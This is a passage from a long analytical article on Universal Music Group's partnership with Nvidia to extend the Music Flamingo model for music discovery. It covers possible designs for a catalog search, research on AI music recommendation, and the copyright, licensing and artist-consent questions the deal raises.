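Kerris talks more about listeners, imagining a catalog they can explore "like an intelligent universe — conversational, contextual, and genuinely interactive". In practice, a listener might ask for a song like the last one but slower, reject the first suggestion because of the singer, and ask again. Kerris also promises safeguards for artists' work, attribution and copyright. The companies disclosed no technical details of this protection, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s latest major AI partnership arrives via tech giant NVIDIA*.

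UMG also argues that the incubator is a "direct antidote" to "AI slop", its term for generic, low-quality AI output. In an October 2025 memo to staff, Grainge had described low-quality AI content on streaming services as "essentially platform pollution". He also wrote that UMG was in serious talks with nearly a dozen companies about new products. According to Music Business Worldwide, he ruled out in the memo licensing any model that used an artist's voice, or generated new songs incorporating the artist's existing ones, without the artist's consent.

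This limit applies only loosely to the Nvidia deal. Music Flamingo outputs text, so a discovery service built on it would not imitate voices or produce songs. The incubator's tools could well do both, so the memo would matter a great deal for them.

"Antidote" is too strong a word for the incubator. Slop is a problem mainly because people upload so much of it, and better tools for professional musicians won't stop them. A good discovery system might help listeners avoid slop, but only if it can recognise it. Music Flamingo was trained to describe harmony and mood, which a competent AI-generated ballad also has, so that training may not help it tell slop from other music.

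### What has happened since January

The March call added little about Nvidia beyond the term "multi-year". Grainge repeated Kerris's remark about the intelligent universe and spoke in general terms of "significant win-win potential in market-led solutions". Music Business Worldwide reports no product or launch date from the call.

UMG presented some evidence of demand from its own survey of 28,000 people in 13 countries. Among those open to AI in music, the most popular use was personalised playlists or music customisation, at 35%. Remixing or restoring old recordings came next at 33%, followed by using AI to remix or personalise songs at 30%. This gives the discovery plan only mild support, because the top option combined playlists with customising the music itself, and about two-thirds of even this receptive group didn't choose it. Among music streamers, 69% were uninterested in AI artists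 and 11% were interested.

The Maryland researchers said more about where the work might lead. Ramani Duraiswami told the University of Maryland that "the whole music industry got really interested" once Music Flamingo started to beat other models. If so, other companies may also have asked about it, which makes the lack of information on whether UMG's deal is exclusive more notable. Sreyan Ghosh, who planned to keep working on the model at Nvidia, suggested that new artists could use it to find potential fans. His team was also discussing ways to detect AI-generated music and identify the copyrighted pieces an AI song draws on.

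Ghosh went beyond UMG's release when he described a service that might generate a song for a listener if the perfect one didn't exist, though he said it would have to do so ethically. Such a service would compete with the artists whose music UMG sells, and UMG seems unlikely to agree to it without strict conditions. Ghosh may have been speaking only for himself, since he also said that the "ChatGPT moment for music is yet to come" and that musicians should love anything his team built.

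The last direct indication of progress dates from 20 May, when *Model Musician*, an article in a University of Maryland magazine, described the model as "one beat closer to reaching your devices" (Dinh, 2026). The model had evidently not reached them yet. The university had used almost the same words in its earlier article, so the phrase is weak evidence of how much the companies had done since January.

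Most of UMG's news in the second half of the year concerned other matters. On 31 July its shares lost a quarter of their value after it reported slower growth in subscription revenue, according to Reuters' *Universal Music shares shed quarter of value on streaming concerns* (2026). In its third-quarter results on 29 October, Universal Music Group (2026) said that subscription growth had accelerated again, and highlighted higher core margins and its purchase of the music-services company Downtown. Better discovery would have to earn UMG money through subscriptions, by persuading people to keep paying for a service or to move to a more expensive one. So far there is no sign that the Nvidia partnership has affected subscriptions.

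Slop was again a main theme when Grainge discussed those results with investors. *Lucian Grainge lobt Frank Briegmann vor internationalen Investoren* (Schlinger, 2026), an article in the German trade magazine MusikWoche, reports Grainge's statement that platforms received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day at the start of 2025 and now receive more than 90,000. In March, Nash had put the number at 60,000. Grainge conceded that the tracks were multiplying faster than the measures against them.

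The two executives' statements about the damage can both be right. Nash told investors in March that the most prominent AI content "barely registers". The ten leading AI acts of 2025 ranked between 7,049th and 92,141st in the world, and genuine listening to AI music was less than half of 1% of the total. In the autumn, Grainge gave the example of the blues, where AI acts had up to five of the top ten albums on some streaming services' charts, without clear labels. The blues is a small part of the market, and it takes relatively few streams to reach the top of its charts. Fans who look for new blues records there have a real problem, even if it barely affects UMG's accounts.

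That fan seems an ideal user for the service that UMG and Nvidia have in mind. But Grainge's main proposal was that AI tracks made unethically should never earn royalties on the same basis as music with real and lasting demand. Detecting AI-generated music is the Maryland team's idea most relevant to his complaint, and a reliable detector might help blues listeners sooner than a richer description of each song.

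By 2 November 2026, when Schlinger reported on the discussion, neither company appears to have launched a product, announced a pilot or named any members of the incubator, so the partnership's public record consists almost entirely of stated plans. Private trials may well be under way, since companies often test such tools without publicity, and ten months is a short time to build a service on a catalog of this size.

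### UMG's other AI agreements

The Nvidia deal is one of at least seven AI agreements that UMG announced in less than a year, and the only one focused mainly on analysing existing music.

| Partner | Announced | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Udio | October 2025 | a platform where users make music with AI |
| Stability AI | October 2025 | creation tools for professional musicians |
| Klay | November 2025 | an AI music platform whose model learned only from licensed music |
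| Splice | December 2025 | AI tools for making music |
| Nvidia | January 2026 | analysis of music for discovery, plus an incubator for creation tools |
| Hook | August 2026 | licensed "fan creativity" on social media |
| ElevenLabs | September 2026 | remixes, mashups and new versions by fans, plus audio tools for artists |

The Udio agreement also settled a copyright lawsuit. Artists choose whether to take part, and users can't download what they make, which keeps it off other streaming services, according to Music Business Worldwide's *3 things you might have missed from Universal’s Q3 earnings call*. The headline of Universal Music Group's August 2026 announcement describes Hook's purpose less precisely, but "fan creativity" suggests remixing. The new platform that Universal Music Group and ElevenLabs announced in September 2026 will use tracks from participating artists only, and ElevenLabs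 (2026) describes it as still in development. Nvidia has a stake in that project too, having invested in ElevenLabs a year earlier.

Remixing seems closer to market than conversational discovery. Spotify is considering charging $4 to $5 a month for a remixing tool, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). Remixing is also easier to charge for, since it lets fans make something they couldn't before, whereas they already expect a streaming subscription to include search and recommendations.

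Angelo (2026), in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*, interprets such licences as a way to turn AI music companies from targets of lawsuits into paying customers. This fits Udio well but, on the public evidence, fits Nvidia poorly. UMG announced no settlement with Nvidia, and the January release doesn't contain the word "licence" in any form, whereas UMG and ElevenLabs put a "multi-year licensing agreement" in their opening sentence. UMG has spent years arguing that AI companies should pay to train on its catalog, so it would probably have announced a training licence with Nvidia just as prominently. The omission is modest evidence that the two companies had not yet agreed on training in January, though TechCentral's readers may have concluded otherwise.

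## How Universal's catalog could be used with the model

Neither Universal Music Group nor Nvidia has published a technical design for the extended model. The clues to its design are the word "extending" and Richard Kerris's wish for a catalog that listeners can explore in conversation. Nvidia could run the existing model over UMG's recordings and store the descriptions it produces, train it further on those recordings, or link it to a database that listeners can question. A finished service would probably combine at least two of these approaches.

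### Three ways to extend the model

The simplest plan is to run the existing model over the catalog. Music Flamingo would process each recording once and generate a caption, without changing its weights. UMG would have to supply the audio files and an identifier for each recording, so that the description of a live version isn't attached to the studio version. If UMG ran the model on its own machines, the recordings would never leave the company.

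Plachouras, Benetos and Pauwels (2026) tested Music Flamingo as a cataloguer in *Extending Music Annotation Schemas*, with discouraging results. They used 21,320 popular tracks that experts had rated from 0 to 1 on 58 attributes, such as how breathy the voice is. They picked seven attributes at a time and had Music Flamingo choose one of five described levels for each. Its ratings were closer to the experts' than those of CLAP, the model that matches sounds with phrases. But a method that ignored the music did better than both. It averaged the experts' ratings for 8 to 128 tracks and gave that average to every other track.

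The comparison is a little unfair to Music Flamingo. Guessing the average keeps errors small when most songs have similar ratings, but it is useless for search because every song gets the same rating. A stronger alternative is a small prediction layer trained on the same few expert ratings and an ordinary audio encoder's vectors. These layers generally did even better, and with 128 rated tracks they came close to a network trained on 12,800. If UMG wants a fixed list of attributes, it would probably get better results by paying experts to rate a hundred or so songs than by using Music Flamingo. Captions make more sense for qualities nobody thought to list.

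Only further training would literally extend the model. UMG would pair its recordings with its own metadata, lyrics and credits, and Nvidia would fine-tune Music Flamingo on the pairs. This could correct some known faults. Official lyrics are better than a speech-recognition program's transcript, and a list of the musicians on a session would contradict a false mention of a drum machine. But credits rarely record the chords or when the strings come in, so experts or software would still have to supply those. UMG's files also have gaps, because another publisher may control the lyrics of a song that a UMG artist recorded. Training also raises a question of permission that the other two plans may avoid.

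Music Flamingo may already have been trained on some of UMG's recordings. Plachouras and colleagues compared their 4,286 test tracks with the documented training sources of Music Flamingo and CLAP, and removing every match left 2,480. Nearly all the matches were with Music Flamingo's sources. Many were based on artist and title alone, so the recordings may differ, but the model may already have learned from about 40% of these popular songs. For well-known music, UMG's accurate labels may therefore be more useful to Nvidia than the audio.

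A database fits Kerris's remark best, and some kind of database is unavoidable because Music Flamingo can't process a whole catalog while a listener waits. Its context of about 24,000 tokens has room for four songs of three and a half minutes. UMG would have to supply current records of each track's title, artist, version, release date and the countries where it is available. Personal recommendations would also require listening histories, and streaming services hold most of those.

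### From a song to a recommendation

Suppose the catalog contains a song, Song A, that lasts three and a half minutes. Music Flamingo processes the recording and writes a caption. A second language model then picks out the main facts and stores them in fields. Ghosh and colleagues used similar records to score captions during training.

| Field | Entry for Song A |
|---|---|
| Genre | folk rock |
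| Tempo | 84 BPM |
| Lyric themes | leaving a home town, a parent's farewell |
| Instruments | voice and piano; bass and drums from 1:10; electric guitar and strings from 2:20 |
| Dynamics | grows steadily until the last chorus |

The system also stores an embedding of the caption, which is a vector of several hundred numbers produced by a text encoder. Captions with similar meanings get similar vectors. The text encoder has to be a separate model because Music Flamingo's own encoder produces thousands of vectors for a song instead of one.

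A listener might ask for songs about leaving home that start sparse and end with a full band. The encoder turns this request into a vector too, and the system finds the few hundred captions whose vectors are closest to it. This step is fast but imprecise. It may return songs about coming home, since their captions share most of their words with captions about leaving.

Length is another difficulty, because the request has about a dozen words and a caption may have 450. Researchers training music generators on Music Flamingo's captions have had the same problem. In *Academic Text-to-Music Grand Challenge* (2026), Hsieh, Lee and colleagues used the model to label a large set of instrumental tracks for a contest. They asked for fewer than three sentences but found the results "overly verbose", so they had a second model shorten them. *Making the Most of Limited Data* (2026) describes a generator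 that was trained first on Music Flamingo's detailed captions and then on shorter ones in the style of real prompts. A music search engine could likewise store a short summary beside each long caption.

Next, the system ranks the songs it has found. In this example, each song gets separate scores from 0 to 1 for its theme, how well it builds from sparse to full, and how well it suits the listener's usual taste. Theme and build each count for 40% of the total and taste for 20%.

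| Song | Theme | Build | Taste | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leaving home, ends with a full band | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| B: leaving home, solo guitar throughout | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| C: a break-up, ends with a full band | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| D: coming home, ends with a full band | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Song A correctly ranks first. But if Song B's caption had one false sentence describing drums and strings in the last chorus, the song's build score might be 0.90 and its total 0.92. The listener would then get a solo guitar piece as the best match for a song that ends with a full band.

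Finally, a language model explains the choice, perhaps by telling the listener that Song A opens with voice and piano and that the strings arrive at 2:20. *Two Views, One Voice* (Yoo and Yoo, 2026) describes a good way to keep such explanations grounded in the data. Its system came third in one track of a 2026 contest in conversational music recommendation, and second for the quality of its explanations. The system separates finding songs from writing about them, and the writing stage receives only the ranked songs and their metadata. This prevents the language model from adding reasons of its own, but it can't remove an error that is already in the database. For Song B, the explanation would mention strings that aren't in the recording, though a timestamp would at least let the listener catch the mistake.

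Music Flamingo would analyze the catalog before a listener searches it. Any capable language model could then handle the conversation. If the listener replies "the same, but less country," that would only start another search.

### How large the job would be

The following estimates round UMG's catalog down to 3 million tracks and assume an average length of 3.5 minutes:

- **Sound:** 3,000,000 × 210 seconds × 25 tokens = 15.75 billion tokens, or about 16 billion. This is 175,000 hours of music, which would take 20 years to play.
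- **Text:** at 452 words each, the captions would come to about 1.4 billion words.
- **Storage:** an embedding of 1,024 numbers takes up about 4 kilobytes, so 3 million of them need about 12 gigabytes. The captions need roughly another 8.
- **Time:** if one chip took 20 seconds to process a song and write its caption, the whole catalog would take about 17,000 chip-hours, or between five and six days on 128 chips.

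Even if the assumed 20 seconds is somewhat off, describing the whole catalog would be a modest job for Nvidia, and the descriptions would fit on a phone. Fine-tuning on every track would take far more computation, perhaps as much as the original training, since MF-Skills contains a similar number of songs. Checking the captions would be the most expensive step. At five minutes each, it would take people 250,000 hours, so UMG could realistically check only a sample.

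### What research on music recommendation has found

Much of the recent research is about systems like the one in the example, but none of the recommenders described below uses Music Flamingo. No published study appears to have used the model's captions or embeddings to recommend songs.

Sound alone is a poor guide to which songs a person will play. In *Adopting State-of-the-Art Pretrained Audio Representations for Music Recommender Systems*, Tamm and Aljanaki (2026) tested nine audio models. For each listener, they averaged the vectors of the songs that person had played and recommended the 50 unplayed songs closest to the average. With the best model, only 3.7% of listeners went on to play any of the 50. Averaging is a crude method, since someone who likes both metal and lullabies is recommended songs that fall between the two. Still, one recommender that learned from listening histories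 as well as audio reached 44.5%.

Tamm and Aljanaki also found that models that were good at analysing music weren't always good at recommending it. Jukebox's vectors contain enough detail to generate music, yet they were among the least useful for recommendation. Music Flamingo's benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence of how much it would help a streaming service.

Information about a song's content looks more valuable as an addition to listening data, especially for new releases. *Progressive Semantic Residual Quantization for Multimodal-Joint Interest Modeling in Music Recommendation* (2025) describes a live test on a streaming platform with tens of millions of daily users. The test added codes to the platform's recommender that combine several kinds of information about each song. Users saved 2.81% more songs overall and 5.98% more songs released within the previous 30 days. Listening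 time for those new tracks rose by 3.05%. These gains are modest, and the new tracks include singles by stars, but the increase in saves was larger where listening data is scarce.

It is harder to judge how well the model could recommend music in conversation. *MusiCRS*, a benchmark by Surana, Namburi and colleagues (2025), tests models including Audio Flamingo 3, Music Flamingo's base model. It uses 477 Reddit discussions about music, each with a linked recording. For each discussion, a model ranks 100 candidates, about eight of which are songs, albums or artists that Reddit users had recommended. The score is the share of those recommended items that appear in the model's top 20, so a random ranking would score about 20%.

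| Model | Recording only | Request only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 21.2% | 22.7% | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 19.3% | 18.2% | 21.9% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 17.4% | 18.4% | 18.0% |

Audio Flamingo 3 did no better than chance, and giving it the music didn't improve its results. The task is hard because the wrong candidates come from the same Reddit community, and many would have been reasonable suggestions. But the best model, CLAP, is a matching model that can't hold a conversation. This supports a design in which Music Flamingo writes the descriptions and another system chooses the songs.

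Searching a full catalog is harder still. In *Reddit2Deezer*, Kim and McAuley (2026) had several systems search 130,010 tracks and albums for the ones that Reddit users had suggested. CLAP, which compared each request with the audio of every item, put a correct answer in its top 20 for only 0.62% of requests. A small language model did so for 17.67%. It was trained without audio and had learned from earlier Reddit conversations what people recommend to each other. However, it writes out an artist and a title, so it is unlikely to name a debut that nobody had discussed when it was trained.

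Conversational recommenders already run on large services in China. *MuChator* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant in Douyin Music, which is owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. A user can tell it about a promotion at work and get a playlist to match. In a test of about a month, it increased the number of days people played music by 46.49% compared with the app's ordinary search. The assistant learned from lyrics, comments, playlists and listening histories, but not from audio. A popular conversational service can evidently work without audio data, though it may well need listening data.

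Such systems also need strict checks. In the same study, 99.3% of MuChator's suggestions were in Douyin's catalog, compared with 49% to 57% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been trained on it. *Melo* (2026) describes a playlist agent at NetEase Cloud Music that improved a measure of playlist retention by over two percentage points in a test with about a million users. Without its safeguards, the agent was faster but misidentified more tracks and artists.

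The most encouraging results for a model that writes about music come from *Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested written explanations on a YouTube Music shelf of unfamiliar songs. Google's Gemini model analyzed each user's listening history in advance, suggested new artists and wrote a personal reason for each. Engagement with the shelf rose by 22.43%. Nearly all of this gain disappeared when the researchers removed only the written reasons, but removing only Gemini's suggestions made no difference to engagement. A separate measure of discovery rose by 8.07%, with a wide margin of error, and that gain depended on both features.

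Deezer had a similar result with captions for its personalised playlists. After a language model took over writing the captions, the share of users who tried a recommended playlist rose by 24.9%, according to *Music Playlist Captioning at Scale with Large Language Models* (2026). People seem more willing to play music when they know why they might like it, and Music Flamingo could supply reasons that refer to the sound itself.

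### Would emerging artists be easier to find?

Universal Music Group promises emerging artists "unprecedented opportunities to be discovered". The best argument for this is that recommenders built on language models rely mainly on what people have written about artists and which songs they have played, and a newcomer has little of either. When Google used Gemini to find obscure artists for YouTube Music, the model sometimes generated names of artists who didn't exist, including "Gavin DeBardeleben" and others assembled from genuine Khmer syllables. Google had to check every name against a database of real artists. A caption made from the recording would give a newcomer's song a detailed description on the day of release, which the system could use both to find the song and to explain it to listeners who have never heard of the singer.

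Artists with no earlier tracks are a small but important part of the problem. They accounted for 6.5% and 15% of the interactions with new tracks in the two datasets that Tamm and colleagues used. Sreyan Ghosh has suggested that artists could use the model to reach likely fans. This would run the same search in reverse, starting with a song and finding people whose favourites have similar descriptions. The idea is sensible, but it requires listening histories as well as captions.

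A description alone would not get a song recommended, however, because every other song in the catalog would have one too. If one track in a thousand fits the request about leaving home, a service would have to rank 3,000 songs to fill perhaps ten places. Rankings tend to favour what a listener already likes. MuChator's last stage of training made its suggestions more personal and more relevant but lowered its score for variety from 63.1% to 51.1%, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits exploration of less popular music. A service could already reserve places for newcomers without Music Flamingo.

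Invented details would also do more harm to a new artist than to a star, because millions of plays show who likes a famous song even if its caption is wrong, while a debut has only its caption. Suppose Music Flamingo detects an accordion and labels a young *sertanejo* singer as forró, the mistake it made with Michel Teló. The system then offers the song to forró fans, they skip it, and the recommender learns that people don't like it. Deezer's captions show a related bias, since popular music tends to get richer descriptions, and its researchers want better tagging for less popular music and underrepresented languages. Music Flamingo should depend less on fame because it starts from the recording, but musicians from traditions it handles poorly would still face the risk of mislabeling most often.

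Many listeners also choose music for social reasons, because friends play it or everybody is talking about it. None of these studies measures that directly, but listening is far more concentrated than differences in sound could easily explain. Among new tracks by artists the listener hadn't played before, Tamm and colleagues found that 20 tracks accounted for a fifth of all interactions, while another fifth was spread over 11,901 tracks. Content-based recommenders suggested the less popular songs too often. That would give unknown artists more exposure, but most of those suggestions didn't match what people played, and a service has little reason to keep making suggestions that people ignore. Many people also don't want to ask for music. On Douyin Music, over 90% of listening time is with the app in the background.

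The largest obstacle is that UMG needs streaming services to adopt the system, and YouTube Music, Deezer, NetEase and Douyin have already built their own without Music Flamingo. A service would also want descriptions of every label's music, because an index of only UMG's recordings would leave out most new artists. Other labels might object if their largest competitor had a say in how the search ranks songs.

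UMG could still offer its descriptions to all services as richer metadata. This would be less exciting than a conversational catalog but much easier to adopt. It would also allow a fair test of whether the descriptions help new artists gain returning listeners. A service could add them to a random half of new artists' songs and count how many listeners return to each artist a month later.

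## Copyright, licences and payment

Nvidia had already trained Music Flamingo on millions of songs when UMG chose to extend it. Nvidia's published documents don't identify the owners of those songs or the terms on which Nvidia used them.

### Where the training songs came from

The fullest statement about the songs' origin is one sentence in the ethics section of the Music Flamingo paper. Ghosh and colleagues write that they rely on "publicly available datasets and/or content licensed for research use". Because of the "and/or", either description could apply to all of the songs or to very few. A publicly available dataset may also have a licence that rules out some uses, even if anyone can download it.

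The researchers cite a source for each older music collection in their list of training data and usually give its length, such as 860.7 hours for the public dataset FMA. The entry for MF-Skills is marked "Ours", with a dash in place of the hours. The model card mentions only "various sources", and the project page describes the songs' genres and cultures but not where they came from. Ghosh and colleagues complain in the paper that most music research relies on private datasets and that large labs often scrape lyrics from websites. The complaint is fair, but MF-Skills is also hard to check because the researchers don't name a source for its songs.

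The published examples include commercial pop, such as the Red Velvet song in MF-Think, but they don't show how Nvidia obtained the recordings or whether it had a licence. Ghosh and colleagues are more open about Audio Flamingo Next, for which they collected raw audio "from the open internet". That statement describes the newer model's additional data, so it isn't evidence about MF-Skills.

According to the ethics statement, Ghosh and colleagues don't release copyrighted audio or lyrics. But they print lines from "The Fate of Ophelia" and "Die With A Smile" on the project page, and many of the training captions also quote lyrics. Quotations this short may well be lawful, but a model trained on such captions learns to quote lyrics itself.

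### Lawsuits over Nvidia's training data

Jamendo, a music platform owned by the Winamp Group, is suing Nvidia for allegedly training Audio Flamingo and Fugatto, a model that generates sound, on the MTG-Jamendo dataset. Jamendo and Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona publicly released this dataset of about 55,000 tagged tracks in 2019 for non-commercial research. Music Business Worldwide reports Jamendo's claim that Nvidia identified the dataset as training data in its own papers. *Audio Flamingo* (2024) cites the dataset, but a citation alone doesn't prove that Nvidia trained on it.

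Jamendo filed its American case in California on 22 June 2026, withdrew it on 9 October and filed a new version on 12 October. Nvidia had not responded by 17 October, according to PayAuthors' *Jamendo refiles its copyright suit against NVIDIA* (2026). Jamendo claims copyright in the dataset as a compilation and in some of the tracks, and alleges that Nvidia broke the licence and the site's terms. Nvidia had earlier rejected Jamendo's invoices, saying the two companies had no contract.

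Jamendo invoiced Nvidia for a worldwide commercial licence, rather than research use, at €289 for each of 55,600 tracks, or about €16.1 million, according to IT之家's *英伟达被诉未经授权用数万首音乐训练AI模型，原告索赔1780万欧元* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site. With interest, this comes to €17.8 million, the minimum Jamendo is seeking. Nvidia refused to pay, so €289 is an asking price rather than a market rate. At that price, 3 million UMG recordings would cost €867 million.

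Jamendo's alternative is statutory damages, which can reach $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. These may be hard to get, because US law generally rules them out for infringement that began before the owner registered the work, and Jamendo registered its dataset only in June 2026. Its Belgian case is further along. A court in Ghent confirmed in June that it could hear a claim for about €16 million, and it has scheduled oral arguments for 24 June 2027.

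Neither account of the US case mentions Music Flamingo. The model's list of training data doesn't include MTG-Jamendo by name, but one line covers Audio Flamingo 3's entire mix of 30 million examples without listing its contents. The case still matters for UMG's plans because, if the courts decide that a research licence doesn't allow a company to train a commercial model, owners of songs in MF-Skills could raise the same objection to a paid service built on Music Flamingo's current weights.

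Nvidia also faces a proposed class action, filed on 26 November 2025 by the owners of three YouTube channels, including h3h3 Productions. Ted Entertainment's *Class Action Complaint* accuses Nvidia of getting around YouTube's protections to download millions of videos for Cosmos, its video model. The suit relies on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on breaking digital locks. Nvidia argues that the law leaves room for fair use because it doesn't forbid bypassing measures that only prevent copying, according to Kim's (2026) *Nvidia Says YouTubers' AI Scraping Suit Undermines Fair Use*.

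At a hearing on 23 July 2026, the judge questioned whether the lawsuit against Nvidia was a copyright dispute (Miller, 2026, *US judge questions if Nvidia AI training lawsuit is copyright dispute*). A litigation map published on 31 August still included the case, with no sign of a dismissal (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026). In similar suits, judges have ruled that Snap and ByteDance must face claims over YouTube scraping (MediaPost, 2026, *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle*; Law360, *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*). An earlier plaintiff, David Millette, dropped a YouTube case against Nvidia in March 2025 but kept the right to sue again.

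Cosmos isn't a music model, so the YouTubers' case is only indirectly relevant to music. A ruling against Nvidia would make it riskier to collect songs, or any other sound, by downloading online videos.

Music publishers are also suing over models that output text, as Music Flamingo does. Fortune (2026) reports that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell have sued Anthropic, accusing it of taking lyrics and sheet music from pirate libraries and lyric sites to train its model Claude. Universal's own publishing company sued Anthropic over lyrics in 2023. Neither suit involves Nvidia, but UMG can hardly argue that a chatbot infringes songs by reproducing their words and also treat Music Flamingo as harmless because it produces text rather than audio.

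### Who may use the model, and is it "fully open"?

On the model card, Ghosh and colleagues call Music Flamingo "fully open" but restrict it to "non-commercial research purposes". Nvidia's OneWay Noncommercial License lets a musicologist download the model and study its descriptions of fado, but prohibits commercial uses such as recommending songs to a streaming service's paying customers.

Nvidia could easily change that licence for its own partner. Other companies' restrictions would be harder to get around. The model card also places parts of the dataset generation under the Qwen Research License, which requires a separate agreement for commercial use, and OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to develop competing models. Nvidia could argue that a model that specialises in describing songs doesn't compete with ChatGPT, although the Music Flamingo paper compares the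 model's scores with GPT-4o's.

A commercial service would therefore need to settle several sets of rights:

| What the service would use | Who could give permission |
|---|---|
| Music Flamingo's weights | Nvidia |
| Training text made under Qwen's and OpenAI's terms | Alibaba and OpenAI, unless Nvidia replaced that text |
| Songs in MF-Skills | their owners, unless the existing licence or copyright law already allows the use |
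| UMG's recordings | UMG, within the limits of its contracts with artists |
| The compositions on those recordings | UMG's publishing company and any other publishers with a share |

Companies rarely publish such contracts, so Nvidia may already have some of these permissions. It could also train a new version on UMG's recordings, with captions from models whose terms allow commercial use. That would be expensive, but it would remove most of the uncertainty about the old data. Fine-tuning the current model would not remove that uncertainty, because the new weights would still depend on what the model learned from MF-Skills.

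Ghosh and colleagues define "fully open" in a footnote to the Audio Flamingo Next paper as meaning that the weights, training data and code will be public, with "full transparency about the training methodology". They add that all releases will be limited to research use because of the training data's licensing and scope.

Music Flamingo meets only part of this definition. Its weights are public, and Nvidia's project page links to its code and to MF-Skills. But the researchers rule out releasing copyrighted audio and don't name the source of the songs, so outsiders can't rebuild the dataset. The researchers also call the model "open-source", a term that by its usual definition excludes licences that forbid commercial use. "Open weights for research" would be a fair description. A thread titled "Fully open?" on the Hugging Face discussion page for *music-flamingo-hf* suggests that at least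 one user had doubts.

### What UMG and Nvidia have promised

In January, Nvidia and Universal Music Group promised to protect artists' work, ensure attribution, respect copyright and promote payment to rightsholders. They have not disclosed how they would do any of these things.

Protection could mean keeping UMG's recordings on its own servers, or preventing the model from printing whole lyrics. The closest thing to a published safeguard predates the deal. In the paper's ethics statement, Ghosh and colleagues say they provide guidance for filtering out long passages of lyrics in evaluations. Such a filter would be useful in a public service, but guidance for researchers doesn't show that UMG or Nvidia has built one.

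Attribution can mean naming a song's singer, songwriters and producer, which a discovery service can do for every song it recommends if UMG's credits are correct. It can also mean identifying which recordings influenced an AI-generated track, which is much harder. Music Flamingo doesn't generate tracks, so this second kind of attribution would matter mainly for the incubator's tools.

Outsiders can't test the companies' commitment to respect copyright without knowing which uses the companies think need a licence. If they believe Nvidia needs permission to train on UMG's recordings, the obvious way to grant it is a contract that specifies the recordings, the permitted uses and what happens to the model's weights when the agreement ends. They have published no such terms.

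Payment may need no new system if the model only helps people find music, since playing a song they discover generates an ordinary streaming royalty. If Nvidia or a streaming service paid UMG for training, however, UMG would have to divide the money, and the companies have announced no formula for doing so. If the payment were $10 million for 3 million recordings, an equal split would give each recording $3.33, of which an artist with a 25% royalty would get 83 cents. A split based on streams would give far more to stars and almost nothing to most newcomers. An artist who hasn't paid back an advance might only see their debt shrink slightly.

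### Describing a song and tracing its influence

Music Flamingo's descriptions can't show which songs an AI-generated track draws on. Suppose a generated track is synth-pop at 125 BPM in F major, with lyrics about being rescued. The model's description of Taylor Swift's "The Fate of Ophelia" contains all of these details, but so could its descriptions of many other songs. A generator could have produced the track without training on Swift's recording. It could also have taken the melody from a slow folk song whose description shares none of these details.

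The simplest attribution method is to compare sounds. Audio fingerprinting reduces a recording to a compact pattern of its strongest frequencies and looks for the same pattern in a database. It is good at finding a copied recording but poor at recognising a tune sung again in a new style. Comparing embeddings can catch looser resemblance. Anyone with the catalog can use either method, but a match doesn't prove influence, because both songs may resemble an older one.

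To measure influence directly, one would have to train the generator again without a particular song:

influence of song *s* on track *y* = loss on *y* without *s* − loss on *y* with all songs

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the track. Suppose the loss is 2.000 for a model trained on everything, 2.030 for one trained without Song A and 2.001 for one trained without Song B. Song A's influence is 0.030 and Song B's is 0.001, so Song A contributed 30 times as much by this measure.

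Training a large model 3 million times would be too expensive, so researchers estimate the result. Gradient methods calculate the direction in which each training song moves the model's weights and the direction that would make the generated track more likely. If the two directions are similar, the song probably helped. In a model with only two weights, the track's direction might be (0.4, 0.2), Song A's (0.3, 0.1) and Song B's (−0.1, 0.2). The dot product with the track's direction is 0.14 for A and 0 for B. A real model has billions of weights, and the estimates are less reliable than this example suggests. Researchers can also make the model "unlearn" the generated track and check which training songs it then predicts less accurately.

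Even a perfect influence score would be an awkward basis for payment. If the training data contains a studio version and a nearly identical live version of one song, removing either changes little because the other remains. Both could score close to zero although the song had a large influence. Somebody would also have to decide whether to pay the rights holders of a thousand songs with tiny scores. Because copyright doesn't protect a general style, stylistic influence alone isn't infringement, and payment for it would have to come from a contract.

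Gradient and unlearning methods also require the generator's weights and training songs, which outsiders rarely have. A licensed partner might provide them, but a company that UMG is suing probably wouldn't willingly.

If a fan selects a licensed song and asks for a remix, such as a reggae version, the service can identify the song to credit from its log alone. This is another reason why UMG's remixing deals may be easier to turn into products than a general system that pays for songs' influence on generated music.

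The Maryland team is still "brainstorming" attribution methods, according to the University of Maryland, and has not announced one. Music Flamingo might help by shortlisting songs for a more exact comparison, but nobody appears to have tested it for this.

### Consent and the artists' share

UMG argues that licensed partnerships give a music company control over how an AI firm uses songs, as well as a share of the revenue. Litigation is slower and less certain. UMG is still fighting in court with the AI music company Suno, which argues that training on copyrighted music is fair use. A contract can also set limits that a court might never order, such as the ban on downloads in UMG's deal with Udio.

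UMG's deal with Nvidia doesn't establish what UMG's artists have agreed to. Lucian Grainge's October 2025 memo requires artists' consent for imitating their voices and making new songs from their existing ones, the uses they are likely to find most offensive, but not for analysis. As Music Business Worldwide reported it, the memo would allow UMG to let Music Flamingo analyse a singer's recordings, and perhaps train on them, without asking the singer. Individual contracts may give some artists more control.

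Irving Azoff, the manager who founded the Music Artists Coalition, an American advocacy group, was sceptical when UMG settled with Udio that month. He warned that companies talk about partnership while artists end up with scraps, and called for creative control, fair compensation and clarity about deals based on artists' catalogs. The Nvidia announcement leaves unclear whether Nvidia may train on artists' recordings and whether UMG receives any money to share with them.

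Songwriters who don't perform have an additional reason for concern, because they have no voice to protect and no recording contract with UMG. Yet Music Flamingo's descriptions of harmony and lyrics largely describe their work. Any payment that goes only to the owners of recordings would not reach these songwriters.

Asking every contributor to 3 million recordings for permission would be slow, and some contributors would be impossible to find. For descriptions alone, a notice and a simple way to opt out seem adequate. For training, it makes more sense to ask first, because the effect of one artist's recordings is hard to remove from a trained model.

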